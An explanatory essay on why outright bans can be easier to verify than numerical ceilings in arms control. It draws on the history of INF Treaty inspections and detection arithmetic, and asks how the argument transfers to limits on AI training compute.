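# Why outright bans can be easier to verify than numerical ceilings, and whether this holds for AI training

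## What do a ban, a ceiling and a quota each ask an inspector to check?

Some arms-control agreements ban a whole class of weapon, while others set a ceiling, a number that neither side may exceed. People who negotiate and monitor these agreements have long held that a ban is easier to check. Their usual example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence involve the same choice, since governments could prohibit the largest training runs outright or give each country an allowance of computing power.

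Suppose a satellite photographs one missile on a road. If the two sides have agreed to have no missiles of that kind, the photograph is evidence of a violation, and the analyst only needs to identify the kind of missile. If they have agreed to have at most 100 each, the photograph alone is not enough to show a violation, because the missile could be the 40th or the 101st, and the analyst cannot tell which without a count of all the others.

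*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, says that a complete ban is "almost always easier to verify" than limits, and that this encouraged the negotiators of the INF Treaty to ban the missiles it covered outright. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State at the time, reasoned the same way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher*. So did the political scientists Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz, in a 2018 column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that otherwise argued for limits over bans. All of them offer this as a point of logic, with the INF Treaty as the illustration.

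### The inspector's questions

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a rule and judging whether that evidence is enough. A United Nations overview divides the work into monitoring, technical analysis and judgement. In the example above, taking the photograph is monitoring, identifying the missile is technical analysis, and deciding that the other side has broken the rule is judgement, which is partly political.

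States do some of the monitoring from a distance through national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state operates without the other side's help. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater relied only on these, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). An on-site inspection is a visit of limited length to a place such as a missile base or a chemical plant to look at what is there.

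Inspectors also need to compare their findings with a baseline declaration, the list of items and sites that each party hands over when an agreement starts. UNIDIR's example is a troop-reduction agreement that begins from a declared 35,000 soldiers and requires a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. Inspectors can interpret later reports only by comparing them with the first figure. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish an incorrect declaration, which misstates the things it lists, from an incomplete one, which leaves things out. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq mostly checked declared material at declared sites, while Iraq had a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

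No verification system catches every violation. Under the standard in UNIDIR's handbook, a system needs only a reasonable chance of detecting a "militarily significant violation" in time for the other side to act. A significant violation is the smallest breach that would change the other party's security. If each side is allowed 100 missiles, one extra would probably make no difference, but a hidden extra hundred would make a large one. The threshold depends on the weapon and on how much the parties trust each other, so two governments can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

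With those terms in place, the rules themselves are easier to tell apart.

A ban allows no objects or activities of a defined kind. The inspector has to check whether a given object or activity fits the definition, and whether anything that fits it exists anywhere the rule applies.

A ceiling permits a given kind of item up to a stated number. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower up to 100 interceptor missiles at a site. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010 that has since expired, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. The inspector still has to classify each item, and then establish the total. Under New START the total also depended on whether each warhead was deployed, since those in storage did not count.

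A quota is a ceiling allotted to one country or company, usually as part of a shared total. (Arms-control documents also use "quota" for the number of inspections a party may carry out.) If three countries agree on 300 missiles between them and take 100 each, an inspector has to establish who owns each missile. Ownership can be disputed even between two parties. During the INF talks, the Soviet Union at first insisted on counting British and French nuclear forces as American, which the United States rejected.

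### The numbers inside a ban

A ban has to define what it prohibits, and the definition often includes numbers. The treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) prohibited a ground-launched missile with a range of 500 kilometres but not one with a range of 499. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, sets out three tests for whether the treaty covered a missile: it had to be ground-launched, be a vehicle for delivering weapons, and have a range inside the band the treaty covered.

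A photograph does not show a missile's range. For missiles the two sides already had, the negotiators therefore listed eight types by name, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. Any other type needed a rule. For a ballistic missile, which follows an unpowered arc for most of its flight, the treaty defined range as the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. A missile that had never flown further than 450 kilometres was therefore outside the ban, even if its engine could have carried it further. For a cruise missile, which flies on aerodynamic lift as an aircraft does, range meant the distance its standard design could cover before the fuel ran out, which an outsider has to estimate.

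The treaty's most serious dispute arose at these edges. In each of its annual reports from 2014 to 2018, the US State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile whose range lay inside the band, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied any violation. Blair and Schwartz also mention doubt about whether Washington had mistaken a sea-launched missile, which the treaty allowed, for a ground-launched one. The dispute was over what kind of missile it was, and the number of missiles had no bearing on whether Russia had violated the treaty.

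Even the INF Treaty included ceilings. Twenty-nine months after it took effect, as the two sides reduced their missiles to zero, neither could have more deployed intermediate-range missiles than would carry 180 warheads, or 200 including missiles in storage. After the last missile had gone, each side could still operate up to 35 launchers for research boosters, rockets that the ban might otherwise have covered. But the ban did end the need to keep counting missiles. After three years none were permitted, so if inspectors saw a missile, they had to establish only whether it was a banned type.

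### Training, inference and compute

The AI models these proposals concern are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, computers set the parameters by repeatedly passing enormous amounts of data through the model, measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting the parameters to reduce the errors. Developers usually start with pre-training on a broad body of data and then fine-tune the model on narrower material. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model produces so many answers that inference can use more computation in total than training.

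Both kinds of work run on AI chips, whose computing power is called "compute." One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares the total number of FLOP in a training run to the distance of a car journey. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is then like the speed of the car. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak speed by that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

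H100-equivalents measure how much computing equipment somebody has, while FLOP measure the work done with it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) get through about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. A thousand of them take 1,000 days to reach the same total. Calculating FLOP from H100-equivalents therefore requires knowing how long the chips ran and on what.

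Regulators are interested in training compute because they want to know how capable a model will be before it is released. Under "scaling laws", a model's prediction errors fall regularly as developers increase compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, still calls compute the best proxy available because developers can estimate it before they start, outsiders can potentially check it, and it tracks cost, so a threshold mainly affects the richest companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large-scale computing requires physical chips and big data centres, whereas anyone can copy data and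 algorithms.

Training compute is becoming a weaker proxy for capability, though. Erben and colleagues point to models that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and to training on data generated by other models. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today could be matched in three years with a sixteenth as much. A fixed number of FLOP therefore yields more capability each year, whereas a missile range of 2,000 kilometres was the same distance in 2019 as in 1987.

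### Four rules for AI

Some arms treaties restrict objects, and others restrict how they are used. The INF Treaty made certain missiles illegal, whatever their owner meant to do with them. Under the 1963 test ban, both superpowers kept their bombs but promised not to explode them in certain places. Rules for AI also restrict either objects or uses, and either kind of rule can be a ban or a ceiling.

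| Rule | Form | Limits | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off all AI chips | Ban | Object | One AI chip in operation |
| No training run above a threshold | Ban | Use | One run whose total FLOP passes the line |
| Cap on a country's chips | Ceiling, or quota if part of a shared total | Object | More H100-equivalents than the country's allowance |
| Cap on the share of compute for one activity | Ceiling | Use | Too large a fraction of FLOP going to that activity |

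The first rule is only loosely a limit on objects, because a chip without power is still a chip. But the rule allows no lawful use of an AI chip, so an inspector who finds one running does not need to ask what it is computing. A treaty would still have to define which processors count as AI chips, since they range from the general-purpose ones in any office computer, through graphics chips, to chips designed for a single algorithm.

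Under a training threshold, by contrast, the chips are lawful and have both permitted and prohibited uses. The same racks could be used to answer customers' questions one week and to contribute to an illegal training run the next. The limit is a total number of FLOP, and drafters have to decide which computation counts toward it. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold to trigger legal duties rather than a ban, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

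A cap on a country's chips again raises the question of which chips count as that country's. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. A chip can therefore be owned in one country, located in a second and used from a third, so the quota's rules must specify which country's total it counts towards.

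A quota requires two measurements. If a government agreed to use no more than a fifth of its compute for training, an inspector would have to know how many FLOP went to training and how many the country's chips performed in total over the same period. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the size of compute resources, and their division between training and inference, among the claims that AI verification might cover. A quota also does not fix the amount of training allowed, because a country that doubled its total compute could double its training and stay within the one-fifth limit.

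## Why would zero be easier to verify than a number?

During the INF talks, Japan and China both pressed the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles everywhere, including those that could reach them. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled in a memoir published by the US Army Corps of Engineers that both governments pointed to the trouble Washington would have ratifying a treaty that left some missiles in place, "since zero was easier to verify than some finite number". By his account, neither mentioned its own safety. Several separate arguments, some stronger than others, support the claim that zero is easier to verify.

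### What a ban takes away

One argument is that finding a single missile is enough to prove a violation of a ban, while proving a violation of a ceiling requires a reliable count. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, imagine inspectors who find 30 missiles at site A in January, 40 at site B in June and 50 at site C in December. The total of 120 appears to violate a ceiling of 100, but the owner may have moved some missiles from A to C between inspections, in which case the inspectors counted them twice. To rule this out, they would have to visit every site at the same time. That would take a great many inspectors, and it would also reveal the location of every missile, which would help an enemy plan a surprise attack.

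Verifying a ceiling also means inspecting the weapons a country is entitled to keep. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of principles for disarmament talks. John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, immediately added that inspectors would have to check the forces each side kept as well as those it gave up. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, replied that Moscow favoured strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the fears behind such objections as partly justified, because the data one agency uses to check compliance can help another aim its missiles. Once a ban has removed all of a country's weapons of a given type, it has none left to protect.

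A ban does not necessarily mean fewer inspections, though. Thomas (1989), in *Verification of limits on long-range nuclear SLCMs*, listed the same places to inspect under a limit on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships and submarines as under a ban: the vessels, factories, maintenance operations and storage sites.

Permitted weapons also make illegal ones easier to hide. Under a ceiling of 100 missiles, a 101st can be built in a lawful factory, carried on a lawful transporter and stored in a lawful shed, and its crew can train on the other hundred. Fetter and Garwin describe the same problem with tanks. An army could hide illegal tanks until shortly before a war, and its soldiers would already know how to use them. Under a ban that also forbids training, test flights and repairs, any of these activities is a sign of a violation. A cheating state would need secret workshops and would have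 to rely on missiles it had not tested for fear of being caught.

How much this helps depends on the weapon. Satellites can easily monitor missile tests, but they have much less to look for when a nuclear warhead is in storage. Fetter and Oelrich (2010), in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, write that dozens of warheads could fit in an ordinary truck or a building the size of a family house. Most modern warheads need maintenance because they contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion and decays by half every 12 years. To keep one such warhead working for another 50 years, a country would have to set aside the tritium from 16 others. But it could also choose a simpler design that needs little or no maintenance, leaving hardly any activity to detect.

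People inside the country can notice violations too. Fetter and Oelrich consider human sources the surest way to find hidden weapons, and even very secretive governments have had defectors from their nuclear programmes. A ban makes such people more useful, because a mechanic who sees one banned missile knows that it is illegal. Under a ceiling, the mechanic would have to know the national total to recognise a violation.

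Finally, a ban leaves the accused government with fewer excuses. Under a ceiling, it can reply that the missile is one of the permitted hundred, that the other side's count is out of date, or that an older missile is about to be scrapped. Fetter and Garwin add that a suspicious total may only cast doubt on the information behind it, leaving the two sides to argue about the counting. Under a ban, the government has to say that the photograph is false or shows something else.

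Those replies can still work. Blair and Schwartz wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that American vagueness about the evidence had made Russia's denials of an INF violation more believable. A government can also turn inspectors away, so a sighting is not necessarily likely, even if it would be conclusive under a ban. Fetter and Garwin expected any cheating government to delay or refuse a visit rather than let inspectors find an illegal weapon, so the other side would usually have to act on refusals and odd movements.

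### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a satellite passes over a country once and has a one-half chance of detecting each missile there, independently of the others, and that nothing else in the country looks like a missile.

Under a ban, the country hides ten missiles. The satellite misses each one with probability 0.5 and all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so it has a 99.9 per cent chance of spotting at least one. An honest country has no missiles to see, so there are no false alarms.

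Now suppose the two sides have agreed on a ceiling of 100, and the country has 110. The satellite detects 55 on average. If the country were honest and had exactly 100, the satellite would detect 50 on average, but the count would vary, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5. A count of 55 is only one standard deviation above the average, so it is quite ordinary for an honest country.

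The analyst has to choose an alarm level that honest countries will rarely reach. If the alarm is set at 59 sightings, an honest country sets it off about 4 per cent of the time, and the country with ten extra missiles sets it off only about 25 per cent of the time. Lowering the alarm to 55 would catch the cheating country 54 per cent of the time, but an honest country would then set it off 18 per cent of the time.

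| Illegal missiles | Chance of an alarm under the ban (one sighting) | Chance of an alarm under the ceiling of 100 (59 sightings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 25% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The ten illegal missiles are equally visible under both rules and add 5 sightings on average. Under the ceiling, though, chance alone changes the number of lawful missiles sighted by about as much.

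Even when the alarm goes off, 59 sightings don't prove a violation, because the country may have only the 100 missiles it is allowed. To prove a violation by counting, the satellite would have to see 101 missiles in a single pass. The chance of that reaches 50% only when the country has about 200 missiles, twice the ceiling.

### When the assumptions fail

To check the ceiling, but not the ban, the analyst has to know how likely the satellite is to see a missile. If the true probability is 0.55 rather than 0.5, an honest country will show 55 missiles on average and set off the alarm 24 per cent of the time, almost as often as the cheat did before. A cheat with 110 missiles can also exploit this by hiding them slightly better. If the satellite sees each with probability 0.45, the chance of an alarm falls to 4 per cent, the same as for an honest country at 0.5. Under the ban, the same effort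 would reduce the chance of catching a country with ten missiles only from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent.

More passes help under both rules. If each pass gives an independent chance of detection, five passes will find a single banned missile 97 per cent of the time. Under the ceiling, adding up the sightings from five passes would detect an excess of ten missiles about 68 per cent of the time, with the false-alarm rate still at 4 per cent. But extra passes do not correct a wrong estimate of how visible the missiles are, because the same error affects every count.

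Sightings may not be independent either. If a country keeps all ten banned missiles in one cave, the satellite will see all of them or none, and the chance of detection falls to 50 per cent. Grouping also makes the count under a ceiling less reliable. Suppose an honest country keeps its 100 missiles at ten bases of ten, and cloud either hides a whole base or leaves it in view. The satellite would then see 60 or more missiles 38 per cent of the time, and most alarms at 59 would reflect the weather more than cheating.

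Look-alikes cause more false alarms under the ban than under the ceiling. Suppose the country has 200 ordinary trucks, and the analyst has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each for a missile. Even if the country were honouring the ban, the analyst would make at least one false sighting 87 per cent of the time. Under the ceiling, the same trucks would raise the false-alarm rate only from 4 to roughly 10 per cent, because two extra sightings make little difference to a count of 50. A ban therefore depends much more on being able to check each sighting, which is harder when the look-alike is itself a weapon in lawful use.

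A one-in-two chance of seeing each missile is also a generous assumption. Fetter and Garwin give a less favourable example, in which 100 missiles lack a required label, so inspectors who see one would know it is illegal, as they would with any missile under a ban. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area where the missiles are, and the inspectors find only a fifth of those within it, so each missile has a 0.2 per cent chance of being found per visit. With 100 missiles to find, four inspections a year would still give an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years.

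With only ten illegal missiles, the same eight visits would find at least one about 15 per cent of the time. Inspectors could not verify a ceiling by counting at this rate, because a country with 100 lawful missiles would produce 1.6 sightings on average in two years, and one with 110 would produce 1.76. So when weapons are hard to find, a ban is still easier to verify than a ceiling, but inspectors may have a poor chance of catching a small violation.

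### How much does one hidden weapon matter?

The main objection to the argument for zero is that ten missiles hidden under a ban and ten extra missiles above a ceiling may not be equally dangerous. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, raised this objection against proposals to abolish nuclear weapons.

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) observed that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought that only fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt its ability to hide the material. He also expected any responsible government to keep some in reserve and to assume that others were doing the same. If a major war threatened, they would all hurry to rebuild their weapons, and "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". So even a handful of nuclear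 weapons could be decisive in a world with no others.

Large permitted forces have the opposite effect, as Schelling showed in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after a surprise attack to strike back, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, because one round of 400 leaves 200 and a second leaves 100. If it has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400.

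These figures show how much cheating would matter if both sides had to keep to the same ceiling. At a ceiling of 200, a handful of extra missiles would be enough for one side to threaten the other's ability to retaliate. At 400, it would need more than 400 extra, and at 800, more than 1,600. This simple example assumes that each missile carries one warhead and that all the targets are in known places. But it shows why the smallest violation that matters can grow faster than the ceiling, and why a low ceiling can be almost as sensitive to cheating as a ban.

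This can reverse the result of the satellite example and make the ceiling easier to verify. If a single hidden missile would matter under the ban, but only an excess of 40 or more would matter under the ceiling, one pass has a 50 per cent chance of catching the smallest violation that matters under the ban and about a 97 per cent chance under the ceiling.

The right comparison is therefore between the chances of catching the smallest significant violation under each rule. American officials have judged both kinds of treaty by whether they could catch a significant violation in time. Fetter and Oelrich quote Paul Nitze applying this standard to the INF ban before the Senate, and James Baker applying it to START, which limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons.

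Whether the ban is easier to verify depends on how many hidden weapons would matter at zero. With the satellite's odds, five hidden missiles under the ban are as easy to catch as 40 extra under the ceiling. If it would take more than five hidden missiles to matter, the ban is again easier to verify.

Fetter and Oelrich think the number is much larger for nuclear weapons, between several dozen and a hundred. A country that cheated would need dozens to attack the bases from which other countries were preparing to respond, or to stop them rebuilding their own weapons, and dozens more to allow for failures, defences and losses. It also could not threaten anyone without revealing that it had cheated, and others could then rebuild their arsenals in perhaps six months to two years.

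A review of about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons found none in which the weapons clearly had a significant influence on the outcome. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan and the United States lost in Vietnam despite their arsenals.

This is useful evidence that a few bombs do not automatically win a dispute, but Fetter and Oelrich acknowledge its limits. Nuclear weapons may have prevented some crises, and those would not appear in the count. None of the crises counted involved former nuclear powers racing to rearm, which is what worried Schelling. Fetter and Oelrich expect the ability to rebuild to discourage cheating, since any advantage would be short-lived, but Schelling expected it to make every crisis more dangerous, because each government would fear rearming second. The two sides therefore disagree more about what governments would do if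 a hidden bomb appeared than about whether inspectors could find one.

Even with a threshold of several dozen weapons, the largest arsenals pose a problem. Fetter and Oelrich estimate that inspectors could confirm a country's declared stock of bomb material to within about 5 per cent. They assume a cheating country could confidently hide a fifth of that margin, or 1 per cent of everything it had produced. Using estimates published in 2005, they calculate that Russia could hide enough for about 600 weapons, the United States about 400, France about 20, China and Britain about 10 each, and India, Israel and Pakistan about one each.

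This uncertainty comes from past production, so signing a ban does not remove it. A treaty that allowed each side several thousand warheads would leave the same amount of material unaccounted for, but a few hundred hidden warheads would matter less than under a ban. Fetter and Garwin report general agreement that a hidden stock is militarily significant only if it is a sizeable fraction of the permitted stock, which under a ban is zero.

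However, Fetter and Oelrich expect confidence that a ban is being obeyed to increase after 10 to 20 years, once any hidden warheads of existing types have come due for maintenance. High confidence might take several decades, until the people who know how to build the weapons are gone.

### Violations too small to see

The detection floor, the size below which a given method cannot reliably find an object or activity, affects a ban and a ceiling differently, as nuclear testing shows. Verifying a total test ban requires detecting even the smallest explosion that would be useful to the country testing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check doubtful cases, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. They did not agree,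 and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests lawful. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit such tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Seismographs pick up explosions of that size easily, and analysts could ignore the small ones. But they had to measure the yield of the large ones, which is difficult because the strength of the signal depends partly on the surrounding rock. From abroad, a lawful test of 140 kilotons might look much the same as an unlawful one of 160.

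### Where the argument works best

The case for zero is strongest when inspectors can recognise the banned object on sight, its owner cannot keep it working without activity that somebody might notice, and the smallest hidden force that would matter is large enough to find. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty met the last condition well, partly because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, many with longer ranges. A single hidden SS-20 would have been a clear violation, but it would have added very little to the arsenal the Soviet Union could lawfully keep. Under a ban on all nuclear weapons, the same hidden warhead would matter far more, and it would be much easier to hide than the missile and its launcher.

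## What did the INF Treaty show about verifying zero?

The United States presented two drafts of the INF Treaty in 1987. The March draft would have allowed each side 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, and the September draft allowed none. Both drafts covered the same governments and missiles, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to see how a limit of zero affected verification.

### From zero to 100 and back

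The first proposal for zero had little to do with verification. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe and meanwhile to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped the SS-20 and two older types. Rose Gottemoeller, who later negotiated New START for the United States, recounts in *Looking Back* (2007) that Reagan had asked for a one-sentence proposal. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who supplied it, did not think the Soviet Union would accept it.

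The Soviet Union refused, and the United States began to offer ceilings instead. In March 1983 it said it would accept any equal number of warheads up to the 572 it planned to deploy, and its negotiators later suggested figures between 50 and 450. The Soviet side rejected any American deployment and walked out of the talks that November, as the first American missiles were arriving.

The talks resumed in 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in principle to limit each side to 100 warheads, with none in Europe. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), written for the Senate, notes that the Soviet limit meant 33 SS-20s, all in Soviet Asia. The United States could keep its 100 warheads on its own territory. Gorbachev made the deal conditional on limits to American missile-defence research,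 then dropped the condition in February 1987.

In Moscow in April 1987, and again in June, American negotiators told the Soviets that verification would become simpler if they gave up their last 100 warheads. This was a bargaining argument as well as a technical one, since Washington had preferred zero from the start.

Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2019) suggest that Moscow was already close to agreeing. Gorbachev told George Shultz in April that he could accept zero worldwide, but Shultz probably had no instructions to pursue the idea. Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained to the Politburo that the Americans "want to keep 100 units". In July Gorbachev publicly agreed to eliminate both missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres and shorter-range missiles that could fly between 500 and 1,000.

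### What zero changed in the draft

Under the March draft, both countries would have kept working missiles, which need spare parts, replacements and occasional test flights. The United States therefore could not ask for a ban on making or testing them. It asked instead that each side broadcast the engineering measurements from its test flights without encryption, so the other could follow what was being tested.

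A limit of zero made a much simpler rule possible. The September draft, which Reagan announced in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1987), included a ban on producing, modernising or flight-testing any missile of these kinds. The Soviet Union had wanted five years to get rid of its missiles, and according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency it would have had to continue testing them during that time to keep them reliable. Once the two sides settled on three years, they could ban testing completely.

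| | Treaty leaving 100 warheads a side | Treaty as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Making and flight-testing the missiles | Lawful, to maintain the remaining force | Unlawful |
| Converting the missiles to other uses | Lawful within limits, under the US draft | Unlawful |
| Inspections at undeclared sites | The US demanded them | None |
| Permanent monitoring at factories | The US proposed it | One plant in each country |
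| Data exchange and inspections at declared sites | Yes | Yes |

The most revealing change concerned undeclared sites. In March 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of "suspect sites", meaning any place where the other side might be keeping missiles. It withdrew the demand late that summer, a few weeks after Gorbachev accepted zero. According to Time magazine, the White House explained that there would no longer be any factories or operating launch sites to inspect.

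Time also gave a less flattering reason, which was that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had realised the Soviet Union might agree and would then have the same right to inspect American sites. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". The government's own history broadly supports this account. According to that history, after July Washington weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspection against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided to settle for less.

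The White House's explanation is also weak on its merits. Once the two sides had emptied all the declared sites, any remaining SS-20 would be at an undeclared one, so a ban gives inspectors more reason to search undeclared sites. But the ban also made it less risky to go without those inspections. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms adviser, conceded to the Senate that no system could rule out missiles hidden "somewhere within the great expanses of the Soviet Union", but argued that without test flights, Soviet commanders would trust those missiles less each year (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*).

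### Counting down to zero

For the inspections, each side first listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with their locations and dimensions, photographs, and site diagrams. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the two governments kept the lists current by exchanging new data every six months, giving 30 days' notice before they started destroying missiles, and reporting each movement of a missile within 48 hours of completing it.

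Inspectors then checked the lists in baseline inspections. In July and August 1988, American teams of up to ten people made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the US inspection agency. Soviet teams made 31 inspections of American sites.

The first American visit shows how the surprise worked. The team gave the Soviet government 16 hours' notice of its arrival in Moscow but did not say which site it wanted to inspect. Some hours after landing, the team's leader named an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia. The Soviets then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the base and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors spent about eight hours checking the site and signed a report with their escorts.

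Soviet negotiators at first expected inspectors simply to count the missiles they were shown. The Americans insisted that inspectors be allowed to look inside any building, container or vehicle on the site big enough to hold a missile, a missile stage or a launcher, and the Soviets eventually agreed.

The inspectors also needed to know exactly what an SS-20 looked like. In the talk *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the first director of the US inspection agency, recalls that Soviet officials initially said the missile was too unstable to leave its canister. They later took one out and separated its two stages, which the Americans measured and weighed with their own equipment.

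Other teams watched as crews burned, exploded or crushed the ballistic missiles and sawed the cruise missiles in half. For the first six months, each side could also dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them. The United States had opposed this because data from the flights might help the Soviet Union maintain a secret force. It agreed after both sides accepted that the missiles would transmit only unencrypted signals needed for safety.

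Before destroying a missile, its owner removed the nuclear warhead and guidance equipment. The treaty did not provide for counting or dismantling warheads, and American negotiators had thought their destruction would be very difficult to verify. The two governments therefore banned the part of the weapon that inspectors could most easily see and measure.

Once a base had no missiles left, the other side had 60 days from the scheduled closing date to make a close-out inspection and confirm that the base could no longer operate missiles. After that, it could return at short notice. Each country could make 20 of these short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Lajoie said his inspectors could still go back and check a former base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

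By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect.

Much of this effort went into counting, which a ban is supposed to avoid. To confirm that a country has gone from 654 missiles to none, inspectors need a reliable starting figure and a record of every missile destroyed, as they would if the target were 33. The ban reduced the work after the missiles were destroyed. The US government had planned for an agency of up to 400 people with a budget of more than $120 million a year, but Lajoie expected that after three years, unless other treaties gave it more to do, it would have only "a very modest mission".

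### What if the first list was wrong?

Inspectors could visit only the sites that the two sides had listed. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who opposed the treaty, told Nitze that, according to Pentagon intelligence, the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they had declared. The State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet figure, and Nitze said it was broadly within the range of American estimates.

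The baseline inspections could not settle this disagreement. Richter reports that they generally confirmed the data the two sides had exchanged. That is good evidence that the lists were correct about the sites on them, but much weaker evidence that the lists were complete.

*Trust But Verify*, a critical article in Reason, argued that the United States did not know how many SS-20s existed and that outlawing them all had excused its intelligence agencies from finding out. This is a fair objection to the claim that a ban reveals hidden missiles. But a treaty that let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s would have started from the same uncertain count, and the legal missiles would have made any hidden ones harder to detect.

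### A lawful missile that looked like a banned one

After the two sides agreed to end production, the United States thought it could do without permanent monitors at missile factories. It changed its mind in October 1987, when the Soviet Union disclosed that part of the SS-20 looked very much like part of the SS-25. The SS-25 was an intercontinental missile, which the treaty allowed, and the same plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural mountains, had assembled both. (The government's history says the first stages were alike. Lajoie says it was the second stages, which were within six inches of being identical.)

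An inspector who saw a missile stage leaving Votkinsk might therefore be unable to tell whether it was lawful. The Soviet side proposed that up to 30 American inspectors live at the plant and watch its gates all year round, which had originally been an American idea. In return, Soviet inspectors would watch a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

Inspection at Votkinsk relied on limiting the plant to one gate for vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage, with a single railway line and a road beside it. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm when a vehicle left, and an infrared device compared the outline of its load with that of an SS-20. The inspectors stopped each railway wagon carrying a missile, measured it, then went inside and measured the canister. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look at the missile.

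An SS-20 could still have been concealed in a casing made to resemble an SS-25. The Americans were preparing to install an X-ray machine that could see through the wagon, the canister and part of the missile. Lajoie admitted that the Soviets were unlikely to try this at the one place in their country with 30 resident Americans.

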